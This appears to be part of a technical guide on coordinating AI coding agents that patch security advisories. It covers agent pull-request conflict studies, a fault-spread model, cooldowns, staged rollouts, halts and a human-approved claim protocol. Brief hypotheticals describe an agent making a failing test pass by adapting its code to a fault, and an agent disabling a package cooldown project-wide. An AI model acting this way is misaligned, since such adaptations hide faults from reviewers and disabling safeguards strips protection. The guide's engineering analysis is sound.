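The second agent's tests confirm that a £60 order qualifies for free delivery and a £20 order doesn't. The first agent's tests pass too. The agents edited different files, so Git merges both changes without a conflict. After the merge, the shop delivers every order of 50 pence or more for free.

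This is a behavioural conflict. The test with the £20 order would reveal it, but that test last ran when prices were still in pounds. A merge queue, which a later section covers, would run the test again on the combined code. It would still miss the conflict if no test used an order below £50.

If the second agent had edited `read_price` itself, perhaps to remove pound signs, Git would have reported a textual conflict and somebody would have had to look at both changes. Textual conflicts take time to resolve, but they prevent the merge. If the first agent had added a required argument to `read_price` in a compiled language such as Java, the compiler would have rejected the combined program before anyone ran it. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) calls this intermediate case a build conflict.

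### How often do agents' pull requests conflict?

Xu and colleagues measured only textual conflicts. They used the same 33,596 agent pull requests as Siddiq and colleagues, from 2,807 public repositories and dated December 2024 to July 2025. In 40.2% of the repositories, at least two of these pull requests were open at once. Nearly four-fifths of the pull requests overlapped with another.

Ten very busy repositories accounted for 91.4% of all overlapping pairs. To keep them from dominating the result, the researchers took one pair from each repository in their sample and repeated the merge. Conflicts occurred in 119 of the 601 pairs (19.8%) in which both pull requests came from the same agent product, and in 48 of the 115 pairs (41.7%) from two different products.

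The gap suggests that agents from different companies conflict more often, but newer work by the same researchers has weakened this interpretation. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) compared the two kinds of pair within the same 60 repositories and found conflict rates of 28.3% and 43.3%. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The researchers no longer claim that mixing products increases conflicts. Pairs from different products were also rare, at 0.5% of all overlapping pairs.

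Subramanian and colleagues also found that in 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs, the two agents hadn't edited any of the same files. These conflicts arose because the branches began at different times. Suppose the first agent starts on Monday and edits `orders.py`. On Wednesday, someone else merges a change to `orders.py` into the main branch, and the second agent starts from there. The second agent never edits `orders.py`, but its branch contains Wednesday's version. When Git compares both branches with Monday's code, it finds two different edits to the same file.

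The first agent's branch is out of date, and it would probably conflict with the main branch even without the second agent. The researchers tried to rebuild the 79 pairs from a common starting point and succeeded with 48, none of which conflicted. The original rates therefore overstate how often two agents' own edits conflict, although a team would still have to resolve the conflicts.

*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) measured this other kind of conflict by merging each agent pull request with its target branch. Of 107,026 pull requests, 27.7% conflicted, with rates ranging from 15.4% for GitHub's Copilot to 32.3% for OpenAI's Codex. Larger changes conflicted more often. The rate was about 10% for pull requests that typically changed two lines and nearly 30% for those that typically changed 25.

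| Study | What the researchers merged | Share that conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Two open pull requests, same product | 19.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | Two open pull requests, different products | 41.7% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, same 60 repositories | Two open pull requests, same product | 28.3% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, same 60 repositories | Two open pull requests, different products | 43.3% |
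| Ogenrwot and Businge | One pull request and its target branch | 27.7% |

Ogenrwot and Businge left out every pull request that had already merged, and a change that conflicts is less likely to merge, so their figure isn't a rate for all agent pull requests. Their sample also came from about 15% of a collection of more than 900,000 pull requests.

A version upgrade changes manifests and lock files. Xu and colleagues found that these made up only 3.9% of conflicted files, while source code made up 84.4%. But a few very large conflicts can dominate a count of files. Counted by pair, 19.2% of the conflicts involved at least one manifest or lock file.

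An advisory would probably raise that share. The pull requests in the study covered many kinds of tasks, while nearly every response to the parselib advisory edits the lock file. Two agents responding to the same alert in the same repository are therefore likely to create a merge conflict in that file, which would at least draw attention to the duplicate work.

Agents can duplicate each other's work without causing a merge conflict. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs of open pull requests with nearly identical titles, and 79.6% of those pairs had no edited file in common. Similar titles don't prove that the tasks were the same. But if two agents replaced parselib in different parts of the shop, each with a different package, Git wouldn't block either change.

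Somebody then has to resolve the conflicts Git does report. In a pilot, Subramanian and colleagues compared 1,469 conflicting passages with the code the repositories eventually kept. In about half, the final code was identical to the later pull request's version. In 23.8%, it matched neither version nor a simple combination of the two. An agent that always kept the later version would often be wrong, and after an advisory the mistake could be serious. If the later pull request came from an old feature branch, keeping its lock file could bring back parselib 2.4.1.

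### How could a fault spread through many open changes?

Fifty open changes form 1,225 pairs. In Subramanian and colleagues' records, the median trial merge took 0.02 seconds, so a script could check every pair for textual conflicts in about half a minute. Behavioural conflicts take far longer to find. If the shop's tests take ten minutes, running them on every pair would need more than 200 hours of computing, and could still miss a failure that occurs only when three changes are combined.

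A fault can also spread from one open change to another, which Russo models as an infection. Two changes are in contention when they are open at the same time and modify the same file. Contention makes it possible for a fault to spread between them, but two further steps must occur before it does.

Suppose 50 agents have open pull requests in the shop's repository, all of which edit the lock file. The first pull request to merge installs a faulty version of a date package that reports every date one day late. When the other agents update their branches from the main branch, they take in the faulty package (Russo calls this exposure), and some of their tests fail.

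If the agents leave their own code alone, the failures have a shared cause, and all the tests pass once somebody corrects the lock file and the branches update again. But one agent may make its test pass by subtracting a day in its own code, which is incorporation, as in the billing example. Once somebody repairs the date package, that agent's code reports every date one day early.

When the failing changes share a cause, one repair fixes them all. Once changes have incorporated the fault by adapting to it, the team has to find and repair each one. Both situations begin with many failing tests, so the team can't tell them apart at first.

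Russo gives each link between contending changes a crossing probability, q, which is the probability that a faulty change passes its fault along that link. It is the product of the probabilities that the second change is exposed to the fault, that it then incorporates the fault, and that the checks and reviewers miss it. As an invented example, if half of the agents update their branches in time, one in ten of those adapts its code to the fault, and the checks and reviewers miss 40% of the adaptations, then q is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 2%.

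The number of links matters as much as q. If k is the number of other changes that a change contends with, a fault that arrives along one link meets the following number of onward links on average:

κ = (mean(k²) − mean(k)) / mean(k)

Each faulty change therefore passes the fault to qκ others on average. If that number is below one, the fault dies out. If it is above one, the fault may keep spreading. The threshold is the value of q at which qκ equals one:

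threshold = 1/κ = mean(k) / (mean(k²) − mean(k))

The formula uses the mean of k² because a fault is more likely to reach a change with more links. Russo illustrates this with two patterns of ten changes. In the first, the changes form a ring and each shares a file with two neighbours, so k is always 2, κ is 1 and the threshold is 100%. In the second, one large change edits nine modules, and each of the other nine changes edits a different one of them. The average number of links is slightly lower, at 1.8, but κ is 4 and the threshold falls to 25%.

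Ten changes are too few for a fault to keep spreading in either pattern. The formula describes a large random graph, a network with the same proportion of changes at each number of links, but with the links placed at random. Russo uses this graph as a reference for comparing repositories and doesn't claim it describes any one of them.

### What happens when 50 changes edit one lock file?

In the lock-file example, each change contends with the other 49. The mean of k is 49 and the mean of k² is 2,401, so κ is (2,401 − 49)/49, or 48. The threshold is 1/48, or about 2.1%, which is just above the invented crossing probability of 2%.

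So close to the threshold, the random-graph model predicts a large average spread. The expected number of faulty changes, including the first, is:

1 + q × mean(k) / (1 − qκ) = 1 + 0.98/0.04 = 25.5

By this estimate, half of the open changes would end up with the fault. The real number would be much smaller, partly because the 50 changes are so closely connected.

The model assumes that nearly every onward link leads to a change the fault hasn't reached. This holds in a large, sparse random graph, where two neighbours of the same change are rarely neighbours of each other. In the lock-file group, any two neighbours of a change are also neighbours of each other, so as the fault spreads, more of its links lead back to changes that already carry it, and it can never reach more than 50 changes.

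If every change has three links, κ is 2 and the threshold is 50%. In a large random graph of this kind, a fault above the threshold can reach a fixed share of all the changes, however many there are. If the changes instead form separate groups of four, in which each contends with the other three, the formula still gives 50%. But Russo points out that no fault can reach more than four changes in that case.

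The order of merging further limits how faults spread. Russo shows with three changes that a fault can spread from the first to the last but may not be able to spread back, because the earlier changes have already closed. The same reasoning applies to the lock file. Suppose the 50 changes merge one at a time and an agent picks up a fault only by updating its branch after a faulty change has merged. A change can then pass its fault only to changes that merge later.

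With q at 2%, each later change raises the expected number of faulty changes by at most 2%. If the fault begins in the first change to merge, the expected total is therefore at most 1.02⁴⁹, or about 2.6 changes, compared with 25.5 in the random graph. With q at 5%, the limit rises to about 11. The 2.1% threshold correctly indicates that a fault has many routes through the lock file, but it poorly predicts how far the fault would spread.

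### How common are these conditions?

Russo reconstructed contention among 33,105 agent pull requests in 2,731 public repositories. In 1,972 of the repositories, no two agent changes contended. For 472, Russo could calculate a threshold, the share of links a fault would have to cross to keep spreading in the reference graph. The median threshold was 56%.

The busiest repositories had much lower thresholds. Thirteen were below 5%, and they contained 42.5% of all changes. One agent product wrote 95.9% of the changes in those thirteen, so the result largely reflects how that product's customers used it. Restricting contention to shared code files made little difference, as ten of the thirteen stayed below 5% and still held 41.2% of all changes.

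These figures measure the opportunity for faults to spread, not whether any did. A threshold of 5% is dangerous only if faults cross links more often than that, and nobody has measured how often they do. The most contended repository had a threshold of 0.35%, but 96% of its contention involved documentation and files that configure automated jobs. An error in a shared document may be much less likely to end up in another change than an error in a function.

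The thresholds also combine seven months of work. A change that stayed open for weeks could contend with hundreds of others that opened and closed in that time. The most agent changes open at once was 139, and half of the 472 repositories never had more than five. Fifty simultaneous changes to one lock file would therefore be unusual, at least by the standards of early 2025. The studies by Xu, Singla and Russo all draw on the same collection of pull requests from that period, so none covers the time since GitHub let users assign alerts to agents.

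Even if failures rose sharply with the number of open changes, contention might not be the reason. Reviewers may have more changes than they can read and let more faults through. After an advisory, contention and reviewer overload could both occur in the same afternoon. To distinguish them, Russo suggests comparing repositories that have similar workloads and similar numbers of reviewers but share their files differently. Failures should begin to rise at different levels of work in these repositories if contention is the cause, and at about the same level if reviewers are overloaded.

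Contention also covers only changes within a single repository. In the 240-service example, the gateway's filter and the library upgrades shared no file, so the model would have no link between them. Monitoring contention in every repository would not have warned a team of the outage.

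## How far do delays, caps and staged rollouts reduce the damage?

Some faulty fixes will pass every check and merge. An organisation can still limit how many of its services install one before somebody notices.

Suppose the company with 240 services, this time without the filter at the gateway, starts rolling out loginlib 3.4.2. The update closes the security hole but also corrupts account records in every service that installs it, and engineers discover this three hours after the rollout begins.

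| How the company installs the fix | Services with the bad version after three hours |
|---|---|
| All services at once | 240 |
| Each service after its own random delay of up to 48 hours | About 15 |
| A first group of 12, then the rest after six hours | 12 |

With the random delay, the figure is 15 of the 240 services because three hours is one-sixteenth of 48. All three figures depend on the discovery taking three hours however many services have upgraded, as it might if a routine data check found the corruption. They also depend on the engineers being able to stop the remaining upgrades at that point. If the engineers can't, all 240 services still install the bad version, only more slowly.

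Many faults take longer to notice when fewer services have them. Suppose engineers learn of the corruption only from customers' complaints, and enough complaints arrive only after 720 service-hours of use (240 services for three hours). With the random delay, five services upgrade each hour, so the bad version has run for 2.5t² service-hours after t hours. That reaches 720 after about 17 hours, when 85 services have the bad version. The group of 12 does even worse, because it runs for only 72 service-hours before the other 228 services upgrade. The company would have to hold that group for 60 hours to catch the fault.

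### Cooldowns, and why an advisory bypasses them

Cooldowns work well against malicious releases that people discover quickly. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* supports the three-day default by reviewing 21 supply-chain attacks from 2018 to 2026 and finding that a cooldown could have filtered out most of them. William Woodruff, who argued for cooldowns in a blog post, looked at ten attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week, according to Nesbitt. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) estimates that even a 12-hour cooldown would have blocked the malicious axios releases.

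Cooldowns in Dependabot and Renovate don't slow the response to an advisory. Dependabot lets an owner change the three-day wait for particular packages or for major, minor and patch releases, but the cooldown option isn't available for security updates (GitHub's *Dependabot options reference*). Renovate's security updates also bypass its cooldown (Renovate's *Minimum Release Age*). Package managers, the programs that install dependencies, have their own cooldown settings, which Nesbitt surveyed.

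| Tool | Cooldown setting | What happens when a fix is urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | Three days by default | Security updates open immediately |
| Renovate | `minimumReleaseAge`; three days for npm packages in its "best practices" configuration | Security updates bypass it |
| npm 11.10 | `min-release-age` | The user can exempt a package from version 11.17 |
| pnpm 10.16 | `minimumReleaseAge` | The user can exempt a package; Dependabot sets the wait to zero for security updates |
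| Yarn 4.10 | `npmMinimalAgeGate` | As for pnpm |
| uv 0.9.17 (Python) | `exclude-newer` | The user can override it for one package |
| Bundler 4.0.13 (Ruby) | `cooldown` | The user sets it to zero |
| Hex 2.5 (Elixir) | `cooldown` | It lifts automatically if the installed version has an advisory |

Coding agents often run the install command themselves, so the package manager's settings affect what they can install. If a project requires releases to be at least seven days old, the package manager won't install loginlib 3.4.2 an hour after it appears unless loginlib is exempt. An agent that turns the setting off for the whole project to get the fix also removes the protection from every other package in that install.

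The exemption for security fixes also gives attackers a reason to disguise a malicious release as one. In the comments on Brockmeier's *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (2026), one reader pointed out that if maintainers can trigger instant upgrades, a malicious maintainer can bypass a cooldown. For Dependabot, the main obstacle to such an attack is the review that an advisory needs before it triggers alerts. The reviewers check that the reported flaw is real, but this doesn't show that the new version is harmless.

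Cooldowns can also fail to delay some routine updates. In the trivy-action attack, the attacker attached an existing version label to new code. Renovate may calculate the change's age from the original release date, so new code under an old label can pass the cooldown immediately. Before version 44.3.1, Renovate could also open a pull request for this kind of change during the waiting period, according to VulnCheck's *Renovate before 44.3.1 authentication bypass via digest updates*. The pull request carried a pending check, but opening it could still start jobs that ran the new code.

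Renovate also applies the waiting period to each version separately. If a maintainer publishes a faulty 1.1.0 and corrects it an hour later in 1.1.1, Renovate can still propose 1.1.0 when that version's wait ends, and replace it with 1.1.1 later. With auto-merge on, the faulty version could merge before Renovate replaces it.

### Caps on pull requests

Dependabot stops opening version updates when five are already open, but GitHub sets no limit on security updates and doesn't count them towards the five. Renovate's *Configuration Options* lists default caps of ten open pull requests per repository and two new ones an hour. Neither cap applies to vulnerability fixes. An owner can set a separate limit on how many of these fixes are open at once, but can't apply the hourly limit or the update schedule to them.

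Even a cap that covered security updates would barely affect the loginlib case, because Renovate and Dependabot apply their caps per repository. Each of the 240 repositories needs only one pull request, so a limit of one per repository would still allow all 240 to open at once.

A cap on open pull requests doesn't control how fast changes merge. If a repository allows five at a time and each takes 15 minutes to auto-merge, up to 20 can merge in an hour. Caps are more useful for reducing conflicts in a busy repository. Five open changes form ten pairs that could conflict, while fifty form 1,225.

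A company could instead limit the rate of merges across all its repositories. At ten an hour, the 240 upgrades would take a day, and 30 services would have the bad version after three hours. The company would have to build this limit into its own merge or deployment scripts, since the bots' settings don't provide it. The scripts would also need to cover coding agents' pull requests, which Dependabot and Renovate don't count.

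### Where to put a random delay

Since Dependabot opens security updates immediately, a random delay has to come later, between the pull request and the deployment. The best place is probably just before the merge, when the tests have run and the owners have had time to read the change. If the company puts the delay after the merge, an unrelated deployment could install the new loginlib before the delay ends.

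The script should choose the delay once for each repository and advisory, then keep it. If it chose again every time it ran, a service could upgrade much later or much sooner than intended. Choosing a new delay for each advisory also prevents the same service from always going first.

An update can become outdated while it is delayed. After React2Shell, the first safe versions needed replacing eight days later, and some later fixes were replaced within hours. A script should therefore check the advisory again when the delay ends to confirm that the proposed version is still the right one.

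Random delay needs no central list of services, so 240 separate companies could use it without knowing about each other. But it can't account for which services are most exposed, and the first few services to respond get no extra monitoring. Stopping the rollout after an early failure is harder to coordinate across companies, because the 200th company may never hear what happened to the first.

### Choosing the first group

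A staged rollout needs more organisation because someone has to choose the first group, watch it and release the next. A company can do this in its deployment system, where it also controls upgrades by people and coding agents. Debian, a version of Linux, stages packages similarly. According to Nesbitt, new packages normally enter its "unstable" edition first and move to "testing" after two to ten days.

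The first group must include the kinds of service that could fail. If the fault affected only 12 of the 240 services, a random first group of 12 would miss all of them slightly more than half the time. If it affected 60, the group would include at least one affected service about 97% of the time. Cloudflare's outage suggests that choosing one service of each important type is better than choosing at random, because only Cloudflare's older server software had the error.

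It is hard to decide which service to patch first when some matter more than others. The billing service may be the most attractive to attackers, which is a reason to start there, but a bad fix would also do the most damage there. One compromise is to start with a less important service that uses loginlib in the same way, then patch billing as soon as that service looks healthy.

Staging a rollout by service doesn't cover every change. In the earlier login outage, the filter removed the new token field for the whole company because all requests passed through one gateway. To stage that change, engineers would have to apply the filter to a small share of requests. If 12 services had already been running loginlib 3.4.2, the clash would have shown up as soon as the filter reached their requests.

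### When should a rollout halt automatically?

An automatic halt stops further upgrades when failures pass a limit, so nobody has to be awake to stop them. A lower limit catches more faults but causes more false alarms. Suppose each service has a 1% chance of failing within six hours for reasons unrelated to the upgrade. Halting at the first failure in a group of 12 would then stop about 11% of sound fixes, compared with 0.6% if the rollout halts at the second.

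Waiting for the second failure makes the halt a little less sensitive. If a bad fix has a 31% chance of breaking each service, as in the earlier example of correlated failures, the chance that at least one of the 12 services fails is 98.8%, and the chance that at least two fail is about 93%. These calculations assume that services with the same fix, good or bad, fail independently of each other. But a shared database failure could easily stop two healthy services at once and trigger the halt by mistake.

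Halting the rollout also depends on measuring something the fault affects. Failed logins are easy to count, but corrupted records may produce no errors. The malicious axios release left the package working normally, so an error rate would not have revealed it. To detect corrupted records in the loginlib case, the company would need to compare some account records before and after the upgrade.

Stopping the rollout doesn't repair the services that already have the bad version, and reverting them reopens the security hole. The remaining services also stay vulnerable. A halt at 2 a.m. should therefore trigger an alert that wakes someone. Otherwise, 228 services may be unpatched the next morning, after attackers have had all night to read the advisory.

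### When does waiting cost more than it saves?

Willison (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, supports the idea but acknowledges the argument that delaying a security fix gives attackers more time to use the flaw. The 240 services let us compare the risk of waiting with the risk of updating immediately.

Assume the fix has a 2% chance of being bad, and that a bad fix damages every service that installs it. Assume also that a break-in harms a service as much as a bad fix does, and that attackers break into each unpatched service with probability e per day.

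If every service upgrades at once, the expected number of damaged services is 0.02 × 240, or 4.8. With a random delay of up to 48 hours, a bad fix reaches only 15, which contributes 0.02 × 15, or 0.3. But the services now wait one day on average, so attackers damage about 240e of them:

Expected damage with random delay = 0.3 + 240e

Waiting is clearly better when e is 0.5% a day, with a total of 1.5 services, but much worse when e is 5% a day and the total is 12.3. The two policies break even when 240e is 4.5, or when e is about 1.9% a day. That rate is close to the assumed 2% chance of a bad fix because the average wait is one day. If only one fix in 500 were bad, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.19% a day.

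The staged rollout does better than either policy under these assumptions. A bad fix damages 12 services, and the other 228 wait only a quarter of a day, so the expected damage is 0.24 + 57e. A shorter random delay also helps.

| Policy | Expected damage at 0.5% a day | Expected damage at 5% a day | Break-even with acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4.8 | 4.8 | |
| Random delay up to 48 hours | 1.5 | 12.3 | 1.9% a day |
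| Random delay up to 8 hours | 2.0 | 3.8 | 7.5% a day |
| First group of 12, held for 6 hours | 0.5 | 3.1 | 8% a day |

The 48-hour delay works badly against fast attackers because most of the waiting serves no purpose. Engineers would find a bad fix in three hours, but the average service waits 24 hours. A company should therefore base the delay on how quickly it can detect a fault, and better monitoring lets it patch sooner.

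The ranking changes if detection depends on complaints. The staged rollout then exposes all 240 services to a bad fix, so the six-hour hold delays the fix without preventing any damage. The 48-hour random delay exposes 85 services, and its break-even rate falls to about 1.3% a day.

Another simplifying assumption is that a break-in and a bad upgrade do equal harm. Engineers can often reverse a bad upgrade, but they can't recover stolen customer data from an attacker. If a break-in does ten times as much harm as a bad upgrade, the break-even rate for the 48-hour delay drops from 1.9% to 0.19% a day. But a bad upgrade that permanently deletes records could be worse than many break-ins.

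The worst cases also differ greatly, which the expected numbers don't show. Acting at once usually damages nothing, but one time in fifty it damages all 240 services. With the random delay, a bad fix damages about 15. The difference matters if the company can repair a dozen services in a day but would close if it lost all of them.

Attacks can also hit many services at once. An average attack rate of 0.5% a day could mean separate break-ins or a 0.5% daily chance that one attacker breaks into every unpatched service. In the second case, the 48-hour delay leaves about a 1% chance of a mass attack, which would reach 120 services on average and almost all 240 if it came early in that period. Under these assumptions, random delay makes a company-wide failure less likely but doesn't rule one out.

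### How soon do attackers exploit a new flaw?

Attackers exploit some vulnerabilities much sooner than others. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analysed 495 vulnerabilities that the security company VulnCheck added to its list of known exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 23.43% of them on or before the day the vulnerability was published, but the median time from publication to evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

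Most published vulnerabilities never appear on such a list. The 495 equal 1.4% of all vulnerabilities published in the same six months, which implies a total of about 35,000. Roughly 200 of the newly published ones, or about 0.6%, were known to be exploited within 31 days. So for a typical advisory, the chance that anyone is known to exploit the flaw in the first month is well below the 1.9% *daily* rate at which the 48-hour delay stops being worthwhile.

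That comparison favours waiting, but only for a typical advisory. Some attacks go unrecorded, and vulnerabilities published late in June had not yet been public for 31 days. The total also includes obscure products that few attackers would target. A flaw in a popular login library is probably far more attractive to attackers than the average vulnerability.

Other measures look more alarming because they cover only flaws that attackers exploited. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that exploitation began, on average, seven days before the patch. In 2018 the average was 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) counts 146 new high-severity or critical flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

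The calculation needs the chance that attackers will break into a particular service on a particular day, and none of these figures gives it. One reader of Brockmeier's article argued that if a network of hijacked computers can profitably probe only 1% of sites a day, most owners can wait a few days. At 1%, the expected loss is 2.7 services with the 48-hour delay, compared with 4.8 for acting at once. The reader excluded flaws that let an attack spread automatically from machine to machine, since attackers may probe for those within minutes, and warned that high-value targets are likely to be among the first sites probed.

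A company can often tell which kind of advisory it has. Garrity describes a directive from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that recommends patching in as little as three days when there is evidence of exploitation, attackers can automate the attack, the technical impact is high, or the system is open to the public. A six-hour staged rollout fits easily within that limit, while a three-day cooldown would use all of it.

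Even two days can be too long to wait before patching. A public exploit for React2Shell began to circulate about 30 hours after disclosure. With a random delay of up to 48 hours, about 90 of 240 services would still have been unpatched at that point. The staged rollout would have finished a day earlier, provided the first group stayed healthy.

The number of advisories is also growing faster than the number of exploited flaws. Garrity found that published vulnerabilities rose by 45% from the previous six months, while known exploited ones rose by 10%. If the trend continues, agents will install more fixes for vulnerabilities that nobody exploits, and each fix could still break something. This strengthens the case for staging ordinary patches, although more of these vulnerabilities may be exploited later.

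### Who finds the fault if everyone waits?

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that people who wait use everyone else as unpaid testers, and writes, "I don't want my security to depend on someone else getting hacked first." If a release is malicious, those who install it early suffer before the registry removes it, and those who waited are safe.

Woodruff replied that most of the testing comes from security companies, which have a financial incentive to find malware quickly. He also expects that some people will always install new releases immediately, so a universal cooldown is unrealistic. The axios attack supports his first point, because scanners flagged the malicious package within minutes, before any victim could have reported it.

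His reply is weaker for honest mistakes. A scanner can recognise a trojan, but it cannot detect that the values in a company's account records are wrong. Somebody has to run loginlib 3.4.2 with realistic data to find out. If every company waited three days for others to do so, they would learn little and all install the faulty version on the fourth day.

If everyone uses the same cooldown, the rush is only postponed, unless somebody finds a problem with the release first. Dependabot's daily schedule can make the rush worse because it checks only on weekdays. With a three-day cooldown, a Wednesday release becomes eligible on Saturday and a Thursday release on Sunday, so both can arrive on Monday morning. But companies choose different cooldowns, and the security company Snyk applies a fixed 21 days to its automatic upgrades, so not everyone's cooldown ends at once.

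Random delay and staged rollout partly address Paterson's objection about fairness. With a random delay, every participant sometimes goes first. A company that stages its own rollout tests the fix on its own services and suffers the effects of any fault. If it also shared what it found, the companies that waited would owe it something.

Paterson prefers an upload queue, in which the registry holds every new package for inspection before the public can install it. Willing testers and security scanners would get it early, and maintainers would receive a notice that might alert them to a stolen account. A queue would protect people who never configured a cooldown, including a developer who installs one package by hand. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better but thinks it would be hard to introduce now that developers expect instant publication.

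A queue would still need an exception for urgent fixes. Paterson points to Debian, whose security team approves exceptions, and suggests that registries charge companies for faster reviews. A queue also gives agents a shared starting time when it ends. If npm released loginlib to everyone at noon on Thursday, agents in thousands of repositories could respond at once.

### Buying time with a temporary protection

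A company can delay installing a fix without leaving the flaw open if it first blocks the attack another way, such as with a firewall rule, or switches off the vulnerable feature. For React2Shell, Vercel put firewall rules in place before the announcement.

In the login example, the services accept tokens issued for other services. The company could set the gateway to reject any token whose audience field doesn't match the service the customer wants to reach. That change would protect every request that passes through the gateway while the 240 library upgrades went out in stages. It would not stop an attacker who could reach a service from inside the company's network.

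Suppose the rule blocks 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The expected damage with a 48-hour random delay then falls from 0.3 + 240e to 0.3 + 24e. At an attack rate of 5% a day, that is 1.5 services instead of 12.3, so waiting becomes much safer than acting at once. With the staged rollout, the expected damage is about 0.5 services.

The rule can also go wrong, and it applies to all 240 services. A 1% chance of blocking every login would add 2.4 expected damaged services and cancel much of the benefit. At 5% a day, the random delay with the rule would still damage fewer services than immediate upgrades (3.9 expected, against 4.8), but at 0.5% a day the company would do better to use the random delay without the rule.

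A gateway rule is at least quick to reverse, and a few minutes without logins may do far less harm than corrupted records. Engineers can first run the rule in a mode that only records which requests it would block, then enforce it for 1% of traffic before the rest. Cloudflare's outage and the one that the gateway filter caused show that temporary protections need the same staging and halts as the fix itself, even if each stage lasts only minutes.

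## How can several agents be made to carry out one agreed response?

Staging a fix limits how many services a mistake can reach, but each agent still chooses its own change. In the 240-service company, a slower rollout of loginlib 3.4.2 would still have conflicted with the gateway filter, because a separate agent had written the filter independently. The company controls all the repositories, the agents' permissions and the deployment system, so it can require the agents to follow a single plan for each advisory and have a person approve that plan before they start.

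### How often do agents duplicate work?

A shared plan would also avoid some wasted effort. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, studied 8,106 pull requests in which coding agents tried to fix something. Project owners merged 65% of them and closed 2,113 without merging. The researchers read a random sample of 326 of those to find out why.

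The most common reason was that another pull request had already solved the problem. This accounted for 72 of the 326 (22.1%), more than failing tests (59) or incorrect and incomplete fixes (50). If the sample is typical, about 470 of the 2,113 were closed for this reason, or just under 6% of all the agents' fixes. The rate varied by agent, from 8 of 91 closed pull requests for OpenAI's Codex to 47 of 148 for GitHub's Copilot. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) also lists an alternative implementation among the reasons for closing agents' fixes.

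Alam and colleagues don't report whether a person or an agent wrote the earlier pull request, so the 22.1% measures duplicated work in general, not how often agents duplicate each other. Most of the fixes were probably for ordinary bugs, which different people notice at different times. An advisory alerts everyone at once, so it would probably lead to more duplication.

### One record and one claim for each advisory

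The company can prevent duplicate work by keeping one record for each advisory. The first agent or person to read the advisory creates the record and claims the job of drafting a plan. Anyone who comes later sees the claim and leaves the planning to its holder. The claim expires after a set time unless the holder renews it.

```text
when an agent or person reads advisory A:
    find the company's record for A, or create one
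    in one indivisible step:
        if nobody holds a current claim:
            add 1 to the claim number
            give the claim to this worker for 30 minutes
        otherwise:
            leave the planning to the claim holder

when a worker submits a draft plan:
    accept it only if the worker holds the current claim
    ask a person to approve, change or reject it

before an agent opens, merges or deploys a change in repository R:
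    allow it only if
        a person has approved the plan
        the plan still matches A's affected and fixed versions
        the plan lists this change for R, and its stage has begun
        no stopping condition holds
        R has no other open change with the same
            advisory, package and target version
```

An agent must check that the record is free and claim it in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two agents that check at the same time could both find it free and both start planning.

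The last condition catches duplicates. If two agents in the billing repository both propose loginlib 3.4.2 for the same advisory, the system allows only one of the pull requests. The 240 upgrades in different repositories aren't duplicates, because each repository needs its own. A flaw may have both a CVE number and a GitHub identifier, so the record should list every identifier for the advisory. Otherwise, two agents could file the same work under different identifiers.

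Matching on these three details can miss related changes. One agent might choose parselib 2.4.3 and another 2.6.0, and the system would treat these as different work even though the shop needs only one. It should therefore flag two target versions for the same package as a disagreement to settle in the plan. The gateway filter has no target version, so automatic matching would not connect it to loginlib. The company would have to require every agent responding to an advisory to add its proposed change to the record.

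### What if the claim holder stalls?

Agents sometimes stop partway through a job. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* attributes 23 rejected pull requests to provider-side problems, such as an agent becoming unreachable or failing while running. Alam and colleagues found that 27 of the 50 unmerged pull requests they sampled from Cognition's Devin were closed for inactivity, although slow reviewers may have caused some of that. GitHub's assignments don't solve the problem, because they don't expire when an agent finds no fix.

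Suppose the billing service's agent claims the loginlib advisory at 10:02 and then hangs. Its claim expires at 10:32, and the search service's agent takes over with claim number 2. The search agent first reads the record to see what the billing agent left behind. At 10:40, the billing agent recovers and submits its plan, still using claim number 1. The system rejects the plan because that claim is out of date. Without claim numbers, the old plan could overwrite the new one.

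A short claim lets another agent take over quickly if the first one stalls, but it may expire while a healthy agent is waiting for a long test. Regular renewals solve this, but an agent stuck in a loop could keep renewing its claim forever. The company could therefore cap the claim's total length at two hours and then alert an engineer.

### What if the advisory changes midway?

The React2Shell fixes show why a plan needs to record which version of the advisory it is based on. If the database changes the fixed version of loginlib from 3.4.2 to 3.4.3 after 12 services have upgraded, the system should stop starting new upgrades and request a revised plan from the claim holder. The 12 services go back on the list because they now need a second upgrade. A spelling correction in the advisory shouldn't stop upgrades, so the system checks only for changes to the affected versions, the fixed version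 and whether the advisory has been withdrawn.

Stopping a rollout when new flaws are found isn't always safer. The first React patch still blocked remote code execution after researchers found further flaws, so a company that halted its rollout on 11 December would have left its unpatched servers open to the worst attack while it rewrote the plan. The person who approves the plan should be able to let the old upgrade continue until the new one is ready.

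### What does the person approve?

For the loginlib advisory, the plan might look like this:

| Step | What agents may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test loginlib 3.4.2 behind the real gateway | Logins work, and billing refuses a forum token |
| 2 | Upgrade 12 services, including each main type | Six hours with normal logins and unchanged account records |
| 3 | Upgrade the other 228 services | All services run 3.4.2, and logins are normal |
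| 4 | Add the gateway filter, which must forward "audience" | Logins still work |

The plan would also say when to stop, for example if two services report unusual login failures, and who decides what happens next.

The order of the steps matters if engineers have to undo one. The upgrade closes the security hole, while the filter only follows the advisory's general advice. If the filter goes in last and logins fail, engineers can undo that latest step and keep the upgrade. In the original outage, the upgrade was the latest step, so undoing it reopened the hole.

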